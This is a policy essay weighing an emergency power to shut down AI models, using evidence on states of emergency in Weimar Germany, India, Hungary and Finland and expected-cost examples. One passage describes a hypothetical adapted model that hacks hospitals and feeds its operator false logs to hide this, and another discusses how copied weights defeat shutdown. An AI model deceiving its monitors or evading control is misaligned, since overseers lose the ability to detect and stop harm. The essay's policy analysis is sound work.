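The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied whether states of emergency damaged sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016. They matched records of declared emergencies to ratings from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess how democratic each country is. The ratings showed 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down, they explained in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They also accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

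*When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) reported that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the second version of the same paper, put the figure at 75 per cent. Both versions describe the same number of countries and the same years, so the difference gives some idea of how much the result depends on choices in the analysis.

These are relative risks, and they sound worse than they are. A 75 per cent increase raises a yearly risk of 2 per cent to 3.5 per cent. Most democracies that declare an emergency remain democracies. Lührmann and Rooney also reported that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in collapse, but this is a share of the declines, not of the emergencies.

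#### Why the figure may be too high

Leaders who already mean to seize power have more use for an emergency, so they probably declare emergencies more often. This alone could produce a figure like Lührmann and Rooney's. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 democracies, 100 have leaders who want to dismantle the system. Democracy erodes in 20% of those 100 countries and 2% of the rest, whether or not they declare an emergency. If 40 of the 100 and 150 of the other 900 declare one, democracy erodes in about 5.8% of the countries that declare an emergency and 3.3% of those that don't.

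| | Countries | Cases of erosion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency declared | 190 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 5.8% |
| No emergency | 810 | 12 + 15 = 27 | 3.3% |

Democratic erosion is 74 per cent more likely under a state of emergency, but this could be true even if emergencies had no effect, because leaders who already intend to weaken democracy may be more likely to declare them. Controlling for income and inequality doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has a dataset of leaders' intentions. Lührmann and Rooney were aware of the problem, and compared a state of emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

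After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used emergency decrees to dismiss more than 140,000 people and close 1,500 civil groups. He had been gathering power for years and might have found another way. But the decrees very likely made a difference, because dismissing that many people through ordinary procedures would have taken a very long time.

#### Why it may be too low

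Other errors push the figure down. Governments often obtain emergency powers without declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found in *This Time is Different?* that many governments used executive decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency during the pandemic. In five formerly stable democracies, the Israel Democracy Institute found leaders using extraordinary powers that the law did not call emergency powers, and sometimes relying on the language of urgency alone. Such cases count as "no emergency" in the statistics, which makes the comparison group look worse and declared emergencies look better by comparison.

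Democracy ratings also miss small abuses, because an expert rating an entire country won't change its score when a ministry ruins one company. A threat that works leaves even less evidence. If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause on 27 February, there would have been no designation or lawsuit for researchers to count.

It isn't possible to say whether selection bias or undercounting causes the larger error overall. For complete democratic breakdown, selection bias is probably larger, because breakdowns are hard to miss and would-be autocrats are especially eager to declare emergencies. For retaliation against a single firm, undercounting is probably larger.

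### Whether stronger powers save lives

A legislator might accept considerable risk in exchange for an emergency power that works. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Emergencies* tested whether such powers work using natural disasters, which suit the test because leaders can't choose when they happen. The data covered 122 countries from 1990 to 2011 and included only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand.

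The comparison scores six features of each constitution from 0 to 1. Three concern how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must consent, and what grounds are allowed. The other three concern whether the government can then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. On average, constitutions grant fairly little of this additional power, with a mean score of 0.22.

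They then estimated how many people died, controlling for the number of people the disaster affected, the country's population and income, its form of government, and several other factors. Governments with more emergency powers lost more people, although they should lose fewer if the powers work as intended. The coefficient on the power a government gains in an emergency was 0.81, with a standard error of 0.30. Because the model uses the logarithm of deaths, a constitution that grants one standard deviation more emergency power than average was associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this association.

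Ease of declaration had no significant overall effect on deaths, although in a further test, earthquakes and floods killed more people where an emergency was easy to declare. Deaths were also higher where emergencies could be declared on a wide range of grounds. In earlier work, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that an easier procedure led to more emergencies over natural disasters but not over political turmoil, apparently because a government that feels threatened declares one however difficult the procedure is.

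The extra deaths in disasters appeared whether or not the government declared an emergency. If misuse of emergency powers were causing them, most should have occurred where an emergency had been declared. Bjørnskov and Voigt noted that their estimates for declared emergencies were imprecise, so they may have missed a difference. But the deaths may also reflect worse hospitals or weaker building inspection in countries with generous emergency clauses, which the model captures only roughly through income, region and government spending. The study gives little reason to think that suspending rights saves lives, and only weak evidence that it kills people.

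### The pandemic

Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so it is the closest thing to a common test of how governments use emergency powers. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020 and recorded seven kinds of violation of democratic standards. A measure counted only if it was clearly disproportionate, unnecessary or discriminatory, or had no end date, so ordinary lockdowns and postponed elections were excluded.

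Only 14 countries had no violations at all. The numbers for each kind varied widely:

| Violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures with no time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation campaigns | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breach of rights that may never be suspended | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

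Governments were far more willing to escape scrutiny than to beat people. The figure for media restrictions is somewhat inflated, because the coders could not always separate new restrictions from old ones and took the general state of press freedom into account. Still, a government can restrict reporting easily and benefit immediately, so this was plausibly the most common abuse.

Edgell and colleagues found no significant link between a country's overall score for violations and its reported deaths (*p* = 0.52). Countries that restricted the media did report fewer deaths, but probably because nobody could check the numbers. With only three periods of data, the study can't prove that the violations had no effect on the virus, but it gives little support to governments that claimed the trade-off was necessary.

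Much of the damage was temporary, so a risk estimate based only on the spring of 2020 would have been too high. *COVID-19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier, and that courts and parliaments in many democracies forced governments to weaken their measures. Governments postponed 80 elections in the two years from February 2020 but held about twice as many on schedule, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*.

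### Weimar Germany: dissolving the body that could say no

Weimar Germany is an example of how a government can turn a temporary power into a permanent one. The main check on paper was parliament's right to cancel any measure the president took under Article 48. But Article 25 let the president dissolve parliament, the only body that could overrule him. He could do so only once for the same reason, and a new election had to follow within sixty days, but a government could always find a new reason.

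Germany's first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 well over a hundred times, at first against armed uprisings and later also for economic measures. He was defending the republic, and parliament mostly went along. But by the mid-1920s, politicians were used to the idea that a decree could take the place of a law.

In July 1930 the German parliament rejected a finance bill from Chancellor Heinrich Brüning, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. Parliament voted on 18 July to cancel the decree, as the constitution allowed, and Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day. Eight days later, with no parliament sitting, the government issued a revised version. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

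After this, parliament could still cancel decrees, but the Social Democrats stopped trying to because they feared that another dissolution would help the Nazis further. In 1932 parliament passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees. That July, Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the government of Prussia, by far the largest German state. A constitutional court ruled three months later that the Prussian ministers kept certain formal rights, but it left Papen's men in charge of the administration and the police.

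Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and President Hindenburg dissolved parliament at his request two days later. When the Reichstag building burned on 27 February, there was therefore no sitting parliament to cancel an emergency decree. The next day's Reichstag Fire Decree suspended all seven rights listed in Article 48 of the constitution until further notice and let the national cabinet take over state governments. Police arrested thousands of Communists before the election on 5 March. On 23 March, with the Communist members in jail or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, parliament gave the cabinet the power to make laws without it. The Fire Decree remained in force until 1945.

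Article 48 was only part of how Hitler took power, since he also had stormtroopers and a mass party. It made his early steps look legal to judges, police officers and civil servants who might otherwise have hesitated. Over the previous three years, it had also accustomed them to following orders issued by decree.

### India: arresting the people who would vote on it

In 1975, India's constitution let the president proclaim an emergency over an "internal disturbance". A proclamation lapsed unless both houses of parliament approved it within two months, and courts could free people the state held unlawfully. These were serious checks, but they applied only after the government had acted.

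On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had broken election law, annulled her election and barred her from elected office for six years. The Supreme Court let her remain prime minister while she appealed, but not vote in parliament, and the opposition called for her resignation. Late on 25 June President Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed signed a proclamation of emergency at Gandhi's request. Overnight, police arrested opposition leaders and officials cut the electricity to newspapers in Delhi. The cabinet learned of the emergency the next morning.

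Both houses of Parliament comfortably approved the proclamation within two months, when many opposition members were in prison. They then amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing it and retroactively rewrote election law in Gandhi's favour. In November, the Supreme Court struck down part of these changes but upheld her election under the new rules. Parliament also postponed the general election due in early 1976.

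India's government eventually detained more than 100,000 people during the Emergency. Nine regional high courts held that prisoners could still challenge an unlawful detention, but the Supreme Court overruled them by four votes to one in April 1976. The government later passed over the dissenter, H. R. Khanna, for chief justice, which probably discouraged other judges from ruling against it.

Then Gandhi called an election for March 1977, lost it, and the emergency ended. *When Democracy Breaks* counts India, along with ancient Athens, as one of the clearest cases of a broken democracy recovering. No legal check forced Gandhi to hold the election, and historians still disagree about why she did, so India's recovery is little evidence that the safeguards of 1975 worked. A review two months after an emergency is declared is of limited use if the person holding the powers can jail the reviewers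 before it takes place.

### Hungary: owning the majority

Under Hungary's constitution, decrees the government issued in a "state of danger" lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament authorised an extension. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán declared a state of danger over Covid-19 on 11 March 2020. On 30 March parliament, where his coalition held two thirds of the seats, extended the decrees in advance with no end date. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* called this indefinite rule by decree. The same law set prison terms of up to five years for reporting on the pandemic that a court found to be false or distorted and an obstacle to the response.

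Parliament withdrew its permission in June, but the government declared a new state of danger in November. In May 2022, as the pandemic justification was running out, the two-thirds majority amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify an emergency. The government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine, and parliament kept renewing it until 2026. Every step followed the rules, partly because the governing majority could change them.

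Some of the Hungarian government's pandemic decrees had little to do with the virus. In April 2020 it declared the land around a Samsung battery factory in the town of Göd a special economic zone. The factory's local business tax then went to the county, which Orbán's party controlled, instead of the town, which the opposition had won six months earlier. No one was jailed, and few people abroad noticed. This case is probably a better guide than the events of 1933 in Berlin to how a minister might misuse a power over companies.

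Orbán's party lost power in 2026. The new government let the state of danger expire on 13 May, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026), citing a European Commission report. So six years of decrees did not prevent the old government's removal, although they may have delayed it.

The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, kept a different emergency. In September his government extended a "state of crisis caused by mass migration", which dates from 2016, until 31 December. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) objected that the conditions that could justify it no longer existed. According to infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026), Magyar argued that even small legal changes could open gaps in Europe's border defences, and promised a lawful replacement within weeks. Lührmann and Rooney had warned that new leaders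 have less reason to restore the old rules while they are still consolidating control. This applies to well-meaning leaders too.

### Finland: an emergency that ended

In March 2020 Finland's government and president jointly found that emergency conditions existed, and the government began to use the country's Emergency Powers Act. The government had to send each decree to parliament at once, and parliament could cancel it. The Constitutional Law Committee, whose members are MPs advised by outside legal scholars, examined whether each measure was necessary.

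On 28 March the government closed the borders of Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, until 19 April. It reopened them on 15 April because it no longer thought it could justify the closure. The emergency powers ended in June. When infections rose again the next spring, the government proposed new limits on movement but withdrew the bill after the committee found it too vague.

Hungary's parliament also had the formal right to cancel a decree, so that right doesn't explain the difference. Finland's government was a coalition of five parties, any of which could object from inside. Members of the Finnish committee also have a strong custom of not voting along party lines. Finland's government had to defend each measure separately, whereas Hungary's parliament approved them all in advance. Finland is a high-trust country that might well have managed with worse rules. Even so, its case shows that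 a government can act within days and still face a real review, which people who want unrestricted power in an emergency often say is impossible.

### From whole countries to a few AI developers

A power to shut down AI models ought to be safer than a state of emergency. Its holder could not suspend rights in general, which was the feature associated with more deaths in disasters. Nor could the holder arrest members of parliament, as the German and Indian governments did. The targets are rich companies with good lawyers, and Anthropic obtained an injunction within a month. A minister also has less to gain, because shutting down a model would not help anyone seize power unless the opposition or the press had come to depend on it.

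Other differences make abuse more likely. A national emergency disrupts millions of lives, so voters and journalists pay attention. An order against one AI company would probably draw less attention, because it mostly affects the company's customers, who can switch to a competitor. Competitors may also welcome the order. With only a handful of developers, an official can use a rule that sounds general to target a single critic. The evidence will be technical and often secret, so outsiders will struggle to tell a pretext from an honest mistake. AI models also give people information, and restricting information was the most common abuse of emergency powers during the pandemic.

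These considerations concern different abuses, so they do not cancel out. A narrow AI power is probably less likely than a state of emergency to lead to entrenchment, and more likely to lead to retaliation or favours for a competitor. A single estimate for "abuse" would hide this difference, so a legislator should estimate the likelihood of each kind separately.

The number of times an emergency power is used matters as much as the temptation to abuse it. If a holder uses the power twice in ten years, and each use has a 5 per cent chance of being retaliatory, the chance of at least one retaliatory use is about 10 per cent. With ten uses at 20 per cent each, it is 89 per cent. All four inputs are guesses, but these are what supporters and opponents of a bill need to argue about. Threats should also count as uses, such as when an official mentions the power in a contract negotiation, even if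 no order follows.

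## Deciding whether AI needs its own emergency power

Whether a shutdown power is worth creating depends on how much harm it would prevent, what officials could do without it, and the risk of abuse. Phillips reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (2026) that President Trump says existing laws are enough to deal with AI threats. Some members of Congress want a dedicated "kill switch". Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when.

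### Emergencies that outrun ordinary procedure

Heavy industry has used emergency shutdown systems for decades. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that these systems halt a process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous, without a prior hearing. Engineers can agree beforehand on what pressure or temperature is dangerous, but there is no equivalent measurement for an AI model, so a person has to decide whether to shut it down.

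*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which someone would have to decide quickly. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't stop the adapted version because it controls neither the software nor the hardware.

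Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six steps, from monitoring the AI system to cutting its electricity. The companies involved can take the first four themselves, up to closing the data centre. If they refuse, a court order is the realistic way to compel them. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power at short notice, and that doing so might not work. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

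This supports a faster legal route, but not necessarily a new power for a minister. Most of the delay in the example comes before anyone notices the problem, and an emergency power wouldn't shorten that. After that, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if a law gives grounds for one. Congress could supply the grounds and leave the decision to judges.

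A ministerial emergency power makes a difference only in emergencies that are too fast for a judge but slow enough for officials to respond, and nobody knows how common those would be. Supporters of the power can rightly argue that waiting hours for a judge may be too slow if the system is copying itself to other computers. But Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work at all against a system that can move faster than officials can find it.

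### The closing window

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) raises the longer-term worry that governments will one day decide to restrain AI development and find that they no longer can. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

The argument starts from the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model may take only a few. Governments can therefore prevent a dangerous model much more easily than they can contain one.

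Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. Even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett concludes that dangerous models have to be stopped before they are trained, and proposes an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computation, with all large groups of chips moved into monitored data centres.

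Such a ban gets harder to enforce every year because reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computation. Estimates of the yearly drop range from threefold to sixtyfold. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would therefore need about 100 in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest. Inspectors who can find a hall with 10,000 chips might never find a back room with 100.

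Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how easily they could undo each one:

| Could governments undo it? | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spreading beyond anyone's ability to track them; society coming to depend on AI |
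| Reversible | 4 | AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections |

These are one researcher's judgments rather than measurements. They matter because Barnett thinks nobody will recognize the point of no return in advance. Developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they train it, and nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing in few places, developing ways to monitor data centres, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China.

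None of these is a shutdown power. Malo Bourgon, who runs the same institute, made a similar distinction in testimony to Canadian members of parliament. According to openparliament.ca, he described an "off-switch" as the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict AI, to be used if the political will exists.

Barnett's argument is a good reason to prepare, but it makes a shutdown power look more necessary and more dangerous. If a shutdown is nearly useless once the weights are out, whoever holds the power must be able to act before release, and perhaps before training ends. The evidence of danger is weakest at that stage and outsiders can check the least of it, so that is also when a dishonest official could most easily defend a pretext.

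Barnett also assumes that keeping the option to restrain AI has few drawbacks. But a government that knows where every large group of chips is, and can see what runs on them, is well placed to decide who may build AI. Governments seldom give such powers back, so creating them may be as hard to reverse as losing them. Barnett's best answer would be that a register of chips harms nobody by itself, and that a legislature can allow inspections now and decide later whether to allow shutdowns. If it waits, however, it may have to write the shutdown law during a crisis.

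### What American officials can already do

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from about 2024, reviewed the existing laws that officials might use on AI models and concluded that, even together, they could not provide a full system of oversight. Officials could still use some of them to do a lot of damage to a single company.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put certain contracts ahead of their other work, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, according to LawAI, officials could use it to keep chips from an unlicensed developer, or order that developer to work on something other than a dangerous model. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the pandemic officials used the Act to get more masks and ventilators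 made, and the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February was also about making a company supply something. Nobody has tested the Act on a frontier model, and it expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

The Act is also a warning about mandate creep, because Congress has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The pipeline may be a good idea, but its purpose is very different from the Act's original one, which was to mobilise industry for the Korean War.

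Export controls let the Commerce Department act fastest, as its June letter to Anthropic showed. But they generally don't cover software that its maker has published, so officials can't normally use them against a model whose weights anyone can download. An order not to publish weights might violate the First Amendment, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks weights may be easier to restrict than other code, because they instruct a computer and people can't read them.

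The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring a national emergency, investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The threat must come at least in large part from abroad, so the Act fits a Chinese company renting American chips much better than an American model malfunctioning inside the United States. It also exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count as either. Presidents have still relied solely or mainly on this law for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The president can renew an emergency every year, but Congress has to pass a law to end it, and the president can veto that law.

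Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is a more obscure possibility. In a declared emergency, it lets the president close or seize certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. A creative lawyer could argue that these devices include many of the computers in a data centre. No president has used this power, and LawAI doubts that one would use it for AI oversight.

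| Law | What officials could try | Main limit | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Redirect chips or a developer's work; demand information | Officials have used it to increase production, not stop it | No independent test of the danger; no AI-specific trigger |
| Export controls | Require a licence for a named company's foreign users | Generally don't reach published software | No advance notice, published reasons or deadline for review |
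| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with foreign users or customers | Needs a foreign threat; exempts some information | No independent finding; the president alone can renew |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize computers | Never used; courts may not apply it to data centres | No advance hearing or independent finding |

### Whether a new law would replace the old ones

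Supporters of a dedicated power can argue that officials will act in an emergency whatever the law says, so Congress should give them a law with proper limits. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that Alan Rozenshtein, who supported Anthropic in court, wrote after the June order that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reached a similar conclusion in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, where he asked for a stated threshold, a written reason, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it.

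Opponents can answer that an official who can't meet the new law's limits could still use export controls. The new law might even make the problem worse, because people will assume that Congress has dealt with it. The argument for replacing stretched laws therefore works only if the new law bars officials from using other laws to shut down an AI model for safety reasons. Even then, a determined official could claim a different reason, as the Pentagon could with a purchasing decision.

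### Political use and regulatory capture

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the June order singled out a company the government already disliked. It warned that any future administration could use the same tool against any "inconvenient" developer. A dedicated power could have the same problem even if the statute set criteria, because officials would still interpret them.

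Amodei proposed such a power anyway in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June, two days before the Commerce letter arrived. He compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if outside testing shows unacceptable risk. The power would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. It would also need "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". This answers R Street in principle, but the essay does not specify the measures.

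In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the ideas got a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and they know best how to design tests that their own models will pass. Sacks had already said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech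 is safe*. He had also suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. A similar suspicion appeared in the left-leaning New Republic, where Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write it.

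Anthropic's proposal would exempt small developers, since it covers only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). But those thresholds could be lowered later, and a successful newcomer would eventually cross them. Regulatory capture is a better argument against expensive testing rules than against a shutdown power, which is most useful against the largest developers. With a shutdown power, the main capture risk is that a developer persuades officials to shut down its rival. Anthropic's financial interest doesn't show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

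According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks also asked why AI companies need government permission to slow down. A company can stop by itself, but its competitors may carry on. If they all agree to stop together, they risk an antitrust suit. Existing law partly solves this problem, because section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust liability when they follow a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggested that developers could use this provision to agree on a pause or a slower pace. Such an agreement would be less open to abuse than a shutdown order because no company has to join, but for the same reason it would not restrain a reckless developer that stayed out.

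### Harm to defenders and dependent services

A justified shutdown also harms people who were using the model for good purposes. Krikorian reported that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs found with an early version of Mythos. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. More than 80 security leaders called the June shutdown reckless because it took a tool from defenders while attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere.

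The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Only 97 of the 1,596 flaws had been patched, and Krikorian said the shortage was of people to sort and fix them. If so, losing the model for a few weeks harms defenders less than one would expect from the number of discoveries, although the model could also have helped them write fixes. The evidence that attackers could turn to another model is also weak. Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and the early version of Mythos in three. A difference of one success in ten is very weak evidence of which model is better, and the June order covered a later version of Mythos than the one tested.

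Users' dependence on AI models is harder to dismiss. A company may have built its customer service, accounts or medical records around one model, and it can't always switch overnight. A decision in Washington could also cut off foreign customers without warning, and the R Street Institute expects other countries to build their own AI in response. An order could avoid some of this harm by targeting one dangerous function or giving critical users time to move, but neither option works if the whole model has to stop at once.

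A separate objection is that a shutdown switch built into the technology would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. An op-ed in CyberScoop made this argument against the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, and compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 plan to put a chip in telephones that let government investigators decode calls. This is a serious argument against giving officials a way to shut models down remotely, but it doesn't apply to a legal order telling a developer to stop a model with the controls it already has.

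A shutdown power may also achieve little in a country with few frontier developers. In September, the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026). Hale's title, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, sums up one objection. A British order could stop a model running in British data centres, but it couldn't stop an American company from training the next one.

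### Whether liability or licensing would be enough

The op-ed in CyberScoop recommends that Congress instead require adversarial testing and better security, and make clear who pays for harm. Liability gives an official much less room to punish a critic than a shutdown power does, because a judge decides after hearing both sides, when the harm is known. Regulators can also obtain strong remedies this way. In several cases about illegally collected data, the Federal Trade Commission reached settlements that required companies to delete the models they had built with it.

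Liability deters harm by making companies expect to pay for the damage they cause. This deterrent is weak when the damage would exceed what the company owns, because a developer worth $50 billion has no more to lose from $5 trillion of damage than from $50 billion. Liability also does nothing to stop an incident already under way. Requiring insurance would help with the first problem but not the second.

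Licensing can prevent harm because developers have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. But officials sometimes discover a fault after approval. American aviation regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, then grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. A licensing system for AI would almost certainly need a power of suspension too, so the choice is partly about where to put the emergency power. A licensing agency would already know the model and have test results to compare with the new evidence. However, it would also be a permanent body that can refuse a licence as a punishment without declaring an emergency.

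### An expected-cost example

Suppose a legislature is considering a shutdown power for the next ten years. Let *e* be the chance of a real emergency in that period, *H* the harm the power would avert in one, *a* the chance that the power is abused, and *A* the harm from that abuse. The power is worth creating if *eH* > *aA*. Each value should count only what the new law would change. *H* therefore excludes harm that a developer would have averted by stopping voluntarily, and *A* excludes harm that a minister would otherwise have caused by abusing export controls.

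The numbers below are illustrative. The starting case has a 2 per cent chance of an emergency in which the power would avert $100 billion of harm, and a 40 per cent chance of an abuse that does $3 billion of harm. Each later row changes only the stated assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected harm averted ($bn) | Expected harm of abuse ($bn) | Net ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
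| The emergency is half as likely | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Developers would stop by themselves in three of four emergencies | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Abuse is certain | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| The law closes older routes, so it adds only a 10% chance of abuse | 2.0 | 0.3 | +1.7 |
| There is also a 5% chance of entrenchment, costing $50bn | 2.0 | 3.7 | −1.7 |
| The emergency is a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe | 10.0 | 1.2 | +8.8 |
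| The same catastrophe, but a shutdown works one time in ten | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

For medium-sized emergencies, small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. A possible catastrophe outweighs everything else, because the chance of abuse can't exceed 100 per cent while the harm of a catastrophe has no obvious limit. So people can agree about how often officials abuse power and still disagree about the bill, if only some of them take extinction seriously. But the last row shows that even those who do should ask whether a shutdown would work, and on that question Barnett's points about copied weights count against the power.

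The harm from entrenchment has no obvious upper limit either. For someone who thinks a permanent loss of democracy would be as bad as a $10 trillion catastrophe, even a 0.1 per cent chance of it cancels the $10 billion benefit. The decision then depends on which of two very small probabilities is larger, and nobody has good data on either. This simple test also leaves out the harm from honest false alarms. Including it would make the power less attractive in every row.

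The same method can test a safeguard, which is worth having if the abuse it prevents outweighs the harm its delay allows. In the starting case, suppose that a second signature takes six hours, cuts the chance of abuse from 40 to 25 per cent, and allows $5 billion of harm in a real emergency. It is worth requiring because it prevents $0.45 billion of expected harm and adds only $0.1 billion. A three-day hearing before the order might cut the chance of abuse to 10 per cent but allow $60 billion of harm in a real emergency. That would prevent $0.9 billion of expected harm but add $1.2 billion, so the hearing would not be worth requiring.

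In the catastrophe case, if waiting for the second signature again allows 5 per cent of the harm to occur, requiring it costs $0.5 billion, slightly more than it saves. Expecting a catastrophe is therefore a reason to oppose even short delays.

Holding the three-day hearing *after* the order avoids the delay. If the hearing ends wrongful shutdowns early enough to cut the harm of an abuse from $3 billion to $1 billion, it saves $0.8 billion. But the court might lift a justified order. If that would allow all the harm the order was meant to prevent, the hearing is still worthwhile in the starting case as long as the court makes this mistake less than 40 per cent of the time. In the catastrophe case, assuming that a shutdown would work, the limit is 8 per cent.

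## Choosing who holds the power

A legislature that creates a shutdown power should give it to someone who can act quickly, understand technical evidence, resist pressure from politicians and companies, and be held accountable for mistakes. The last two aims conflict, because a holder who is protected from pressure is also harder to correct.

### Six candidates

A minister can sign an order within hours, and voters know whom to blame for it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give an emergency power to the Commerce Secretary. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give one to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But few ministers are AI experts,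 and all have critics, donors and elections to think about.

An executive agency has more expertise. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Agency scientists can recognise a weak case for a shutdown, but the head of their agency works for the president.

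An independent commission is an agency run by several members who serve fixed terms. Traditionally, the government can't dismiss them over a disagreement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) worked this way until 2025.

A multi-member board can consist of agency heads or outside experts who meet to decide particular questions, so it need not be a permanent regulator. The EU's AI Board, with one representative from each member country, gives advice but can't shut anything down. Boards can act quickly if their members already know the subject. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening US regulators had approved protecting all its deposits. This required a two-thirds vote of the Federal Reserve's board, a two-thirds vote of the deposit insurer's board, and the agreement of the Treasury Secretary after consulting the president.

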